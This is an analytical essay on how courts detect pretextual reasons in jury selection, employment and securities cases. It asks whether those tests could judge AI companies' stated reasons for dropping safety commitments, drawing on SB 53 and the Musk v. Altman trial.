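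Supporters see the law as a way to gather evidence before regulating further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says it relies on companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. According to the paper, California still has to settle how detailed the frameworks should be, among other questions. The answer will also affect when companies have to justify a change, because a company with a vague framework can change what it does without modifying the text.

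No challenge to a justification has become public, and it is unclear whether any company has published one expressly to satisfy this clause. The best-known complaints concern the duty to follow a framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the episode embarrassing because the law lets a company pick its own plan, "changing it as needed", so long as it is honest about it. The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the group complained again in September, saying OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments for its newest models, including on loss of control, and had not done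 so.

It can also be hard to say which document the law covers. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and keeps it separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, from which it removed its commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the policy as a "voluntary framework", and the company issued five new versions of it between February and July 2026. If the law covers only the compliance framework, a developer can weaken its better-known promises without owing California a justification. But the statute defines a framework by its content, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could argue that a voluntary policy fits that definition, whatever the company calls it.

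AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with similar laws passed in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows the Californian text and appears to include the duty to justify material changes. It takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to record how and why they updated their safety frameworks, and to send the updated version to the EU's AI Office within days. Recording why a framework changed is closer to stating the operative reason than justifying the change is. But only the regulator is sure to see the full document, since the public may get just a summary.

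### Reasons that directors give shareholders

Securities law has dealt with false reasons for longer. In *Virginia Bankshares, Inc. v. Sandberg* (1991), a holding company that controlled 85 percent of a Virginia bank wanted to buy out the remaining shareholders at $42 a share. The bank's directors asked those shareholders to vote for the deal, saying they had approved it because it offered a "high value" for the shares. Sandberg, a minority shareholder, sued, alleging that the directors did not believe this and had recommended the deal because they thought they would otherwise lose their board seats. A jury agreed that the statements were false and put the shares' value at $60.

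Justice Souter, writing for the Supreme Court, concluded that people can sue over a statement of reasons or opinion, rejecting the directors' argument that it isn't a statement of fact. When directors write "we approved this because the price is high", they make one factual claim about themselves, that this was their reason, and another about the subject, that the price is high, and either can be false. Souter also doubted that directors' reasons are too hard to prove, since boards normally keep records of them.

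But Souter then held that a shareholder cannot win by proving only the first kind of falsehood. If the price really was high, it does not matter legally that the directors cared about their seats. He feared that shareholders would otherwise sue over nothing but what another court had called the "impurities" of a director's "unclean heart". Sandberg had evidence of both kinds of falsehood, including evidence that the bank's property was worth more than its accounts showed. She still lost, because the deal would have gone through without the minority's votes and she could not show that the false statements had caused her loss.

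If the hospital were a company and had told its shareholders that it was closing the clinic because attendance had halved, they could not sue under this rule, since attendance had in fact halved. This would hold even if minutes proved that the board wanted to sell the building. Souter expected few cases in which a board misstated its motive but told the truth about the underlying facts. Securities law differs most in those cases from the census ruling, where the Court rejected a sound reason because the Secretary had not acted on it.

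*Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) dealt with sincere opinions. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes. Before selling shares to the public, it filed a registration statement in which it said it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from those drug makers. Investors sued under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers untrue statements of fact in a registration statement and omissions that make the document misleading.

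Justice Elena Kagan held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor assumes that a company has some basis for what it says it believes. A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer, or after its lawyers told it the opposite, leaves out something the investor would want to know. But it need not report every doubt. Investors would not expect to hear, for example, that one junior lawyer disagreed with six senior ones. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply this test.

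Kagan's rule covers some cases of self-deception that *Virginia Bankshares* does not. Suppose the smoke-alarm company had sold shares after dropping its pledge, and written in its registration statement that it believed homes would be safer without the laboratory's tests. Most of its board sincerely believed this, but its finance team knew that the laboratory had found two serious faults. An investor could argue that the statement was misleading because it left out those faults.

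### AI companies that sell shares

An AI company preparing a stock market listing, as Anthropic began to do in 2026, has to describe its business and main risks in a registration statement. Explaining a changed safety commitment there carries more legal risk than using the same words in a blog post. Investors who sue over a registration statement under Section 11 do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, while for statements elsewhere they usually have to show that it lied or was reckless. The safe harbour for predictions, which protects many statements by listed companies about their plans, also does not apply to an initial public offering.

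A company might write, "We ended our commitment to outside testing because we believe our internal tests are equally effective." The company is asserting that it holds this belief, that the belief was its reason, and that it has some basis for the comparison. If the internal tests are clearly worse, an investor can challenge the statement as false about the tests, provided she can also show that the company didn't believe it. If the company believed it but had never compared the tests, or its own safety team had reported that the internal ones were worse, she has a claim under *Omnicare* even though everyone was sincere. If the tests are equally good but the company's real reason was to save money, she probably has no claim.

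Lawyers check registration statements line by line, so the filed version of a reason may be more careful than the one executives gave when they announced the change. A critic can compare the two and ask why a reason given in every interview is missing from the filing, though the lawyers may have cut it only because they thought it too vague or too hard to support. A company can also avoid the risk of being sued over a misleading reason by giving none. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot use the main antifraud rule to sue over pure silence, only over statements that an omission makes misleading.

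A false reason must also matter to investors, who can recover only for losses. If a company drops a safety commitment to earn more but gives a different reason, an investor may be content with the true one. She would have a case if the explanation hid something that later cost the company money, such as tests showing that its product was dangerous. People who relied on the commitment for their own safety cannot sue under securities law unless they also bought shares.

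## How reliably the tests find hidden motives

The rules on pretext assume that a judge or jury can usually tell an actual reason from an invented one. This is hard to check because nobody has a separate record of what a manager was thinking. Researchers have tried to get around this with experiments in which they control the facts, for example by changing only a candidate's race or telling some people to lie. They have also studied large numbers of real decisions to find patterns that no single case would reveal.

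### Reasons that people believe themselves

Sommers and Norton (2007), in *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, asked college students, advanced law students and practising lawyers to play a prosecutor with one peremptory strike left. As Morrison describes the exercise in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, the case rested heavily on DNA evidence, and both remaining jurors had a drawback for the prosecution. One knew about police misconduct and the other distrusted statistics. Some participants read that the juror who knew about misconduct was Black and the one who distrusted statistics was white, and the others read the reverse.

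Participants struck the juror who knew about misconduct 77 percent of the time when he was Black and 53 percent when he was white. They struck the sceptic 47 percent of the time when he was Black and 23 percent when he was white. Yet they rarely mentioned race, and 96 percent gave either police misconduct or statistics as their most important reason. Sommers and Norton concluded that people are reluctant to admit the influence of race even when they don't know that the law restricts race-based strikes.

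A judge who questioned one of these participants would have found little to object to, because the participant's reason was true and relevant to the case. Comparing the two jurors would have proved nothing, since they had different drawbacks.

The experiment shows that race influenced the group, but it can't identify which people it influenced. On these figures, if the juror who knows about misconduct is Black, 77 of 100 participants strike him, and 53 would have struck him if he were white. If nobody favours Black jurors, race made the difference for 24 of the 77, or 31 percent. A judge who asks of each strike whether race was more likely than not decisive should accept all 77 explanations, and 24 of them will be wrong. For the sceptic, race again made the difference for 24 participants, but only 47 strike him, so the share is 51 percent. By the same standard the judge should reject all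 47 explanations, and 23 of those rejections will be wrong.

Other experiments suggest that people who give such reasons often believe them. In six studies of hiring and college admissions, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004, *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*) asked people to choose between candidates with different strengths. Participants inflated the importance of whatever qualification their preferred candidate had. The researchers argue that this lets people judge by race or sex while appearing unbiased to themselves and to others.

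Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, found something similar when they asked people to assess applicants for police chief, some streetwise and others with more formal education. Participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strengths the male applicant had. In a further experiment, participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex, and the bias disappeared.

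If the participants had been looking for a cover story, they could still have preferred the man and found another excuse. They didn't, which suggests that adjusting the criteria was part of how they reached their decision. Another possible explanation is that they were embarrassed to contradict themselves in front of a researcher. Either way, it is useful to know whether an organization set its criteria before it knew which choice they would favour. The hospital board's figures would be much better evidence of its reason if, a year before anyone offered to buy the building, the board had written down how few patients would justify closing the clinic.

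These findings suggest that the honest-belief rule may often protect people who have talked themselves into a convenient reason.

Some false reasons, however, are plainly deliberate. In an article for the trial consultants' magazine The Jury Expert, Sommers describes a 1986 training video in which a Philadelphia prosecutor advised colleagues to avoid "Blacks from low income areas" as jurors. Morrison quotes a trial lawyer who admitted that he is tempted to lie when he has to justify a strike, since "we all know that pretext is the name of the game here."

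In a later experiment, reported in *Racial Bias in Jury Selection Hurts Mock Jurors, Not Just Defendants* (2023), 298 people chose whether to strike a Black or a white juror from a case with a Black defendant. They too struck the Black juror more often and gave neutral reasons. A warning against using race eliminated the difference, although the researchers had expected it to lead people to invent more elaborate reasons. People can apparently correct this bias when someone reminds them of it, whether or not they were aware of it before.

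Real prosecutors have had a warning of sorts since 1986, when *Batson* forbade strikes based on race. Sommers reports that David Baldus and colleagues studied 317 capital trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997 and found that the ruling had "no effect whatever" on prosecutors' strikes against Black jurors. Unlike the volunteers in the experiment, who gained nothing by striking a Black juror, a prosecutor who believes that Black jurors are more likely to acquit has a reason to ignore the warning.

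Experiments of this kind also call for some caution because they are small and the stakes are low. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes attempts to repeat 274 findings published between 2009 and 2018, and 151 of them (55 percent) held up. The studies by Norton, Sommers and Uhlmann predate that sample. The basic result about jurors, at least, recurred in the 2023 experiment, and counts of real strikes point the same way.

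### Judging whether someone is lying

In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), the Supreme Court told trial judges that in judging why an attorney struck a juror, "the best evidence often will be the demeanor of the attorney." Research on lie detection suggests that demeanor is poor evidence.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether strangers were lying. They were right 54 percent of the time, when guessing would usually have given 50 percent. They recognized 47 percent of the lies but also mistook 39 percent of the truths for lies. Observers were therefore only about 1.2 times as likely to think someone was lying when the person was lying as when the person was telling the truth. If there was already a 20 percent chance that someone was lying, an observer's impression that they were would raise it to about 23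 percent.

Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they badly want others to believe them, so an honest executive defending an unpopular decision may seem deceptive. But they left out studies in which the people judging had training or special aids, or knew the speaker. A jury also has more evidence than the people in these experiments did, because it sees documents and hears lawyers cross-examine the witnesses. The finding is therefore a reason not to trust a witness's manner, but it doesn't show that trials are unreliable.

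People detect lies much better when they can compare a statement with evidence the speaker doesn't know about. Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall (2006) tested this in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* with 82 police recruits and a staged theft. In this type of experiment, some volunteers steal a wallet from a briefcase in a shop, while others only move the briefcase to look for a film. Both groups leave fingerprints on it. The researchers trained half the recruits to keep quiet about such evidence until the suspect had given a full account. A thief is tempted to deny having touched the briefcase, while an innocent person has no reason to leave it out. The trained recruits judged 85 percent of suspects correctly, compared with 56 percent for the others.

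If the recruits were equally good at recognizing liars and truth-tellers, a trained recruit's verdict of "lying" would have a likelihood ratio of 85 to 15, or 5.7. It would raise the probability that someone is lying from 20 percent to 59 percent. The same verdict from an untrained recruit would raise it only to 24 percent.

The Apple case followed the same sequence, though nobody planned it as an interview technique. Apple's vice-president of finance testified about the date of the commission before the judge obtained the documents that contradicted him. If he had known she would read them, he could have given an account that fitted them. In an earlier experiment by Hartwig and colleagues that used a staged theft, liars who learned of the evidence at the start of the interview gave accounts that fitted it as well as innocent people's did.

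### What a changed story proves

Courts treat a changing explanation as a sign of pretext because an honest person is describing something that doesn't change. Research only partially supports this argument. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines 52 studies with about 4,370 participants and measures four kinds of consistency. It reports the gap between liars and truth-tellers in standard deviations, a measure of how much people vary.

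| Kind of consistency | Gap, in standard deviations | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | 0.22 | Liars slightly less consistent, but the result is fragile |
| Between one person's statements at different times | 0.05 | No difference |
| Between members of a group | 0.39 | Inconclusive |
| Between a statement and other evidence | 1.38 | Liars much less consistent |

If consistency follows a bell curve with the same spread among truth-tellers and liars, a randomly chosen truth-teller will match the outside evidence better than a randomly chosen liar about 84 percent of the time. For consistency between statements made at different times, the figure is about 51 percent.

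Liars do well under repeated questioning because they prepare a story and stick to it, whereas honest people reconstruct an event from memory each time and recall different parts of it. Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues (2003) sent some pairs of volunteers to lunch and told others to pretend they had gone. In a second interview, the honest volunteers added more new details than the liars did, and the lying pairs agreed with each other more than the honest pairs did. In a later experiment by Aldert Vrij and colleagues (2009), lying pairs contradicted each other more than honest pairs did when the interviewer asked a question they had not prepared for, such as who finished eating first.

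An organization with a press office can easily keep its explanation consistent. If five executives give the same reason in nearly the same words, they have probably read the same briefing. Honest and dishonest organizations both write such briefings, so the executives' agreement is very weak evidence that the reason is true. An interviewer would learn more by asking each of them when the subject first came up or who argued against the decision.

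The experiments do not show that courts are wrong to count every change of explanation as evidence of pretext. They mostly measured whether people added, dropped or repeated details, and direct contradictions were rare, with only three in the lunch study. Prosecutor Lanier's two accounts of why he struck Eddie Hood gave different main reasons, which is a larger change than adding a forgotten detail. The liars were mostly students whom a researcher had told to lie about a simple event, and few had anything to lose. A lawyer explaining a strike is describing his own reasoning, which people may recall less reliably than an event like a lunch.

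Still, the research supports discounting changes that only add or omit detail and giving more weight to those that follow the discovery of contrary evidence. Interviewers who reveal what they know a little at a time find that liars alter their stories to fit each new fact. The Pentagon's retreat from its claim that Anthropic could shut down its model during an operation looks more like the second kind of change, though the Pentagon could also have been correcting an honest mistake.

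### What strike rates and win rates show

*A Stubborn Legacy* (Grosso and O'Brien, 2012) examined 173 capital trials, held after *Batson*, of people who were on North Carolina's death row in 2010. Prosecutors struck 52.6 percent of the eligible Black jurors and 25.7 percent of the others. Differences other than race, such as views on the death penalty, could have caused some of that gap. After adjustment for the known differences, the odds that a prosecutor would strike a Black juror were still about two and a half times the odds for other jurors.

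The adjusted gap is smaller when expressed in probabilities rather than odds. If a prosecutor has a 26 percent chance of striking a particular white juror, the adjusted odds imply about a 46 percent chance for a similar Black juror. In that case, roughly four in ten of the strikes against such Black jurors would not have happened if the jurors had been white. Factors that prosecutors noticed but the researchers could not measure could explain the gap, but only if they differed by race and strongly affected strikes.

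State appeals courts almost never found discrimination in jury selection. Daniel Pollitt and Brittany Warren (2016), in *Thirty Years of Disappointment*, looked at 114 North Carolina appeals decided on the merits since 1986. In none of them did the judges find discrimination against a minority juror once the prosecutor had given a reason. The state's highest court first found such discrimination in 2022. *Whitewashing the Jury Box* (2020), a report from Berkeley's law school, counted 683 decisions by California's courts of appeal between 2006 and 2018. The courts found a *Batson* violation in 18 of them, or 2.6 percent.

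The low success rate on appeal is weaker evidence that judges missed pretexts than it looks. If a trial judge upholds an objection and seats the juror, the defendant usually has nothing to appeal, so in most appeals a trial judge has already accepted the prosecutor's reason. Appeals judges then defer to that decision because they did not see the lawyers. But the North Carolina figures on strikes do not come from appeals, and they suggest that racial strikes were common in the same years that the appeals courts found none. Together, the two sets of figures are much stronger evidence of missed pretexts than the low success rate alone.

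Employment claims have a low success rate too. Kevin Clermont and Stewart Schwab (2009) found in *Employment Discrimination Plaintiffs in Federal Court* that claimants won 15 percent of the job discrimination cases that federal courts decided between 1979 and 2006, compared with 51 percent of other civil cases. Many people take this gap as proof that the courts fail victims of discrimination.

Most claims never reach a decision. In *Individual Justice or Collective Legal Mobilization?* (2010), Laura Beth Nielsen and colleagues followed a sample of 1,672 federal discrimination cases filed between 1988 and 2003. More than half settled. About 6 percent went to trial, and claimants won about a third of those. An employer that knows it discriminated, or fears what its emails will reveal, has a strong incentive to settle. If many do, the claims left for judges will be weaker than average.

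Claimants can win at the same rate whether judges catch every pretext or miss half of them, depending on which claims employers settle. Suppose employers face 1,000 claims and discriminated in 300 of them. If they settle 240 of these sound claims and 260 of the unsound ones, judges are left with 60 sound claims and 440 unsound ones. Judges who make no mistakes will find for claimants in 60 of the 500 cases, or 12 percent. Now suppose employers settle only 180 of the sound claims and 320 of the unsound ones, which leaves judges with 120 sound claims and 380 unsound ones. If the judges miss half the sound claims but make no other mistakes, claimants again win 60 of the 500 cases.

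Appeals offer somewhat better evidence of a problem. Clermont and Schwab found that appeals courts reversed about 41 percent of the trial losses that employers appealed, but only about 9 percent of those that claimants appealed. Employers may choose their appeals more carefully, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. The gap suggests that appeals judges are too sceptical of juries that believe employees, though it doesn't show how many pretexts the judges miss.

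### Organizations learn the tests

Once people know what courts look for, they can supply it. *Batson's Appellate Appeal and Trial Tribulations* summarizes a common complaint that lawyers can still make prejudiced strikes if they take a few routine steps to hide their intent. In the 1990s, a training course for North Carolina prosecutors included a handout headed "Batson Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives", which listed reasons a lawyer could give for a strike, such as body language and unsuitable clothes. Such a list might help a prosecutor who needed an excuse as much as one who honestly disliked a juror's manner.

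Employers have done something similar with policies and records. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied 1,024 federal court opinions on employment from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated grievance procedures, anti-discrimination policies and formal evaluations as evidence that an employer had behaved fairly, often without asking whether these measures worked. Judges were more likely to do this when claimants had little power, and when the judges had to decide something about the organization that they couldn't observe directly.

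A grievance procedure can catch a prejudiced manager, and an employer that fears a lawsuit may evaluate people more carefully. But a policy's existence is poor evidence that it has these effects. Castilla and Benard (2010) note that organizational theorists have long argued that companies adopt practices partly for symbolic reasons. In their experiments, people acting as managers gave men larger bonuses than women who performed equally well when the company described itself as a meritocracy. The bias was weaker or absent when the company did not describe itself that way.

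As employers adapt, a court also learns less from a good record. Suppose that employers at first keep a full disciplinary file in 80 percent of honest dismissals and 30 percent of pretextual ones. A full file is then good evidence of honesty, and a missing file is three and a half times as likely in a pretextual dismissal (70 percent against 20). After lawyers advise everyone to keep files, the figures rise to 95 and 90 percent. A full file is now only very weak evidence of honesty. A missing file is still twice as likely in a pretextual dismissal, but it is too rare to help a court identify many of them.

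Some signs of pretext are harder for an employer to prepare for. An employer can write warnings for a worker it wants to dismiss, but it can't easily go back and discipline the colleagues whose similar mistakes it ignored. It also can't control what other organizations have recorded about it. This may be another reason to rely more on comparators and outside evidence than on the quality of the employer's paperwork.

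### Rules that no longer ask about intent

Washington's Supreme Court concluded that *Batson* was not working and adopted General Rule 37 in 2018. Under the rule, a trial judge must refuse a strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, even without finding that the lawyer meant to discriminate. The rule defines this observer as someone who knows that unconscious and institutional bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has kept people off juries in the state.

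The rule also lists reasons that are presumptively invalid because lawyers have long used them to exclude minority jurors. They include distrusting the police, having a close relationship with someone who has been arrested or convicted, living in a high-crime neighbourhood, and having a child outside marriage. Three of the prosecutor's four explanations in *Pitchford* concerned the two jurors' convicted brothers and the young, unmarried father. In Washington, those three would have been presumed invalid, however sincere the prosecutor was. A lawyer who objects to a juror's body language must also raise it promptly, so that the judge can check.

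California followed with section 231.7 of its Code of Civil Procedure, which has applied to criminal trials since 2022 and civil trials since January 2026. It requires a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would see race or another protected trait as a factor, defined as more than a mere possibility but less than more likely than not. If a reason is presumptively invalid, the lawyer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it is unrelated to the juror's group and bears on the juror's fairness. The judge may consider only the reasons the lawyer gave. *Chenery* similarly holds agencies to their stated grounds, and Souter wanted a similar rule for employers in *Hicks*.

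These rules suit the evidence from experiments, since a judge no longer has to decide whether a lawyer is lying or has fooled himself. They will also block some innocent strikes. In the calculation based on Sommers and Norton's figures, 53 of the 77 participants who struck the Black juror familiar with police misconduct would have struck him if he were white. A judge who refused all 77 strikes would block more than two innocent strikes for every one that race decided. Such errors are acceptable in Washington and California because the penalty is mild. The lawyer loses one strike, and nobody has to call him a racist. Making an employer pay damages because an observer *could* think that race played a part would be much harder to defend.

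Appeals courts have enforced the new rules, but it is less clear how much the rules have changed what lawyers do. In *State v. Tesfasilasye* (2022), Washington's Supreme Court overturned a conviction because an objective observer could have seen race as a factor in the prosecutor's strikes of two jurors. Such a decision shows that the new standard is easier to meet than *Batson*'s, as intended, but not that lawyers now make fewer racial strikes. The 2023 experiment offers some hope because a simple warning removed the bias, but the participants were not prosecutors trying to win a trial.

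Counting the minority jurors who serve would not be enough to evaluate the change either. Sommers points out that many people never reach the courtroom because voter lists omit them or the summons goes to an old address. *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) accordingly proposes reforms to several stages of jury selection and trial. A better evaluation would compare strike rates for similar jurors before and after the change, as Grosso and O'Brien compared them across races. It would also need to track the reasons lawyers give, because lawyers can learn a list of invalid reasons as easily as they learned the old list of acceptable ones. Distrust of statistics, for instance, is not on Washington's list, so a lawyer who gives that reason for striking a Black juror can lose only if the judge thinks an observer could view race as a factor in the strike.

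## Which standards carry over to AI companies' reversals

Apart from a few duties in California law and securities law, an AI company that drops a public commitment need not give its real reason, or any reason. Anyone who wants to hold such a company to the courts' tests for pretext therefore has to argue for borrowing them. The argument needs five premises:

1. Outsiders who doubt a company's explanation are asking what courts ask, whether the stated reason moved the decision.
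2. The signs of pretext that courts rely on are also informative outside court.
3. Outsiders can get the evidence they need to look for those signs.
4. There is a motive worth exposing, even though companies may lawfully seek profit.
5. The way courts divide the burdens of proof suits public judgment.

The argument, the judgments on each premise and the sorting of standards at the end are the author's own, and no court has adopted them. They support borrowing much of what courts do, but outsiders see so little of the evidence that they can rarely be as confident as a court.

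### What outsiders want to know

Many people who complain about a reversal care about something other than motive, such as whether an AI model is safe under the new policy. To find that out, they should examine the policy and the model, since the board's reasons will hardly help. Courts in discrimination cases also ask a narrower question than most critics do. Melvin Hicks had to show that his employer acted because of race, while critics of a company often don't suspect it of any particular motive.

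The difference from discrimination cases doesn't prevent the standard from carrying over, because in the census ruling Roberts rejected the stated reason without identifying the actual one. The point about safety is correct, but people also need to know why a company broke its last promise to decide whether to trust the next one. Suppose a company drops a three-month safety test and promises a different one. If the old test missed real faults and the company dropped it for that reason, it will probably keep the new test for as long as it works. If it dropped the old test because the delay cost it sales, it will probably drop the new one the first time that happens again. The company could publish the same policy with the same explanation in either case, and only the operative reason would differ.

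### Whether the signs work outside court

Witnesses choose their words carefully because they can go to prison for lying. Spokespeople simplify, executives improvise in interviews, and honest companies contradict themselves in public fairly often. A contradiction that is strong evidence of pretext in testimony may therefore be weak evidence in a press interview.

This is a reason to give some signs less weight, but not to ignore them. A changed explanation or a skipped procedure is informative because of how people make and explain decisions, which is the same in companies as in court. The experiments on consistency, for example, took place in laboratories rather than courts. Companies also prepare some public statements nearly as carefully as testimony. If a company's registration statement contradicts its blog post, it is much harder to blame the contradiction on a careless spokesman.

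Selective searching is a more serious problem. Suppose a critic checks an honest company's reversal for 20 independent signs of pretext, each of which appears by chance in 10 percent of honest reversals. He will find two on average, and he has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. In court, the other side would point out the signs he didn't find, as the village did in the Arlington Heights case. Outside court, he has to disclose them himself, ideally by writing down what he will look for before he starts and then reporting everything he checked.

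### What outsiders can find out

In 2023 and 2024, 16 technology companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities, labeling AI-generated images and sound, and protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in each company's own publications through the end of 2024.

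The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. A zero on an indicator means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its commitment. At least ten companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but describing defences in detail may help attackers. Only one of the eight commitments was to report anything publicly.

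High scores could be just as uninformative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, many because they made no models that produce either. The commitments were also so vague that the two people scoring each company initially agreed on only 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. They had to decide, for example, what counted as protecting children. Meta got the point for working with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

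The companies' reasons are even harder to check than their actions, because checking them depends on minutes, drafts and private messages that no company has promised to publish. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, each followed by a public report on what the company has done to meet it. Such reports would help critics establish that a reversal took place, but would help much less in finding out why.

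The premise that outsiders can get the evidence is therefore the weakest of the five, and it holds only for some kinds of evidence. Outsiders can compare old and new versions of a policy or interviews from different dates, and they can check what a company tells investors against what it tells the press. Occasionally they get a leak, a whistleblower's account or documents from a lawsuit. They normally cannot get internal records like those that decided the Apple case.

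A company's refusal to publish its records is very weak evidence of pretext. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of honest companies publish the internal records behind a reversal and 2 percent of companies with a pretext do. Silence then raises a 20 percent probability of pretext only to 21 percent, because nearly all companies stay silent. Publication lowers it to about 5 percent, so a company with a genuine reason can gain a lot by publishing, provided that readers have some assurance it hasn't left out unfavorable records.

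### Three weeks of evidence and no finding

The lawsuit over OpenAI produced internal evidence that outsiders usually lack, but it ended without a ruling on what the evidence showed. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would not be organized "for the private gain of any person". Musk donated about $38 million. By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the research and discussed other structures, including a link with Musk's car company, Tesla. That September Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed themselves to the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

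Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, saying this would help it raise capital while still serving its mission. OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the subsidiary. Musk sued in 2024, and in January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who had also presided over the Apple case, refused to dismiss his claims against OpenAI before trial.

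The judge's order in *Musk v. Altman*, published by FindLaw, quotes Brockman's private notes, which came out in discovery. In November 2017, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie." Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The judge thought a jury could infer an intent to deceive from the notes.

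No jury decided whether the founders had meant what they said. Musk's fraud claims depended most directly on that question, and he dropped them just before the trial, as Fortune (2026) reported. He went ahead with claims that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched itself. Over three weeks the jurors heard evidence that included Brockman's notes. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

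On May 18, 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Under the verdict form, jurors who found both claims out of time had to skip every remaining question, including whether anyone was liable (Chakraborty, *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its answer. OpenAI's lawyer called the decision "a substantive one", while Musk's pointed out that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust" (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

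The jurors must have thought that Musk knew, or should have known, what OpenAI was doing years before he sued, but their verdict did not settle why OpenAI did it. Even a verdict on the charitable trust might have left that open, because managers can breach a trust for a good reason.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) takes three conditions for accountability from Mark Bovens: others must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The trial went a long way towards meeting the first two conditions, then stopped. Readers of Brockman's notes have to interpret them without findings about which witnesses were truthful, what Brockman meant, or how far one founder's private wishes influenced the organization.

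On the public evidence, OpenAI's stated reason for setting up the subsidiary, its need for capital, looks genuine but may be incomplete. The founders were discussing that need in 2017, more than a year before the change. OpenAI gave the reason when it set up the subsidiary, and Altman repeated it under oath seven years later. Invented reasons seldom have such a long history. Brockman's notes suggest that he also wanted to get rich and to be free of Musk, which would make this a case of mixed motives.

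The notes are stronger evidence about the assurances to Musk than about the reason for the later change. Even if Brockman falsely assured Musk in 2017 that he was committed to the nonprofit, OpenAI could still have told the truth in 2019 about needing capital. The notes are also weaker evidence against Altman than against Brockman, because Altman didn't write them and had sent his enthusiastic email several weeks earlier.

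The public has the notes because Elon Musk, who is very rich, was willing to pay for the lawsuit. He had founded a competing AI company, xAI, a year and a half before he sued, and OpenAI's lawyers called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Few reversals will attract a plaintiff with so much money and so strong an interest in suing, so what the public learns about companies' motives will depend partly on who opposes them.

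### Why a lawful motive can matter

Courts often decline to examine motives at all, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes vice officers in an unmarked car were patrolling a "high drug area" of Washington when a truck waited unusually long at a stop sign, turned without signalling and sped off. The officers stopped it, supposedly to warn the driver about his driving, and found drugs. Their department's rules discouraged plainclothes officers from making ordinary traffic stops. The defendants argued that the stop was lawful only if a reasonable officer would have made it to enforce the traffic laws.

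The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this test, which it saw as an indirect attempt to regulate pretext. The driver's traffic violations were enough to justify the stop. The justices also doubted that judges could work out what a hypothetical officer would have done, since police practices vary from place to place. They added that someone stopped because of his race can still challenge the stop under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

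Company law has a similar tradition in the business judgment rule. Judges presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. A shareholder can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake, but otherwise judges will not second-guess the decision. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs sued over the majority owner's refusal to install lights for night games. The owner allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. An Illinois court dismissed the case because the shareholder had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. Defenders of the rule usually argue that judges know less about business than directors and judge with hindsight, that fear of lawsuits would make boards too cautious,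 and that unhappy shareholders can replace the directors or sell their shares.

A company's defender can make a good argument from these two traditions. If the company was free to change its policy and the new policy is defensible, its motive is nobody else's business. Everyone knows that companies want money, so a company that doesn't mention that motive deceives hardly anyone.

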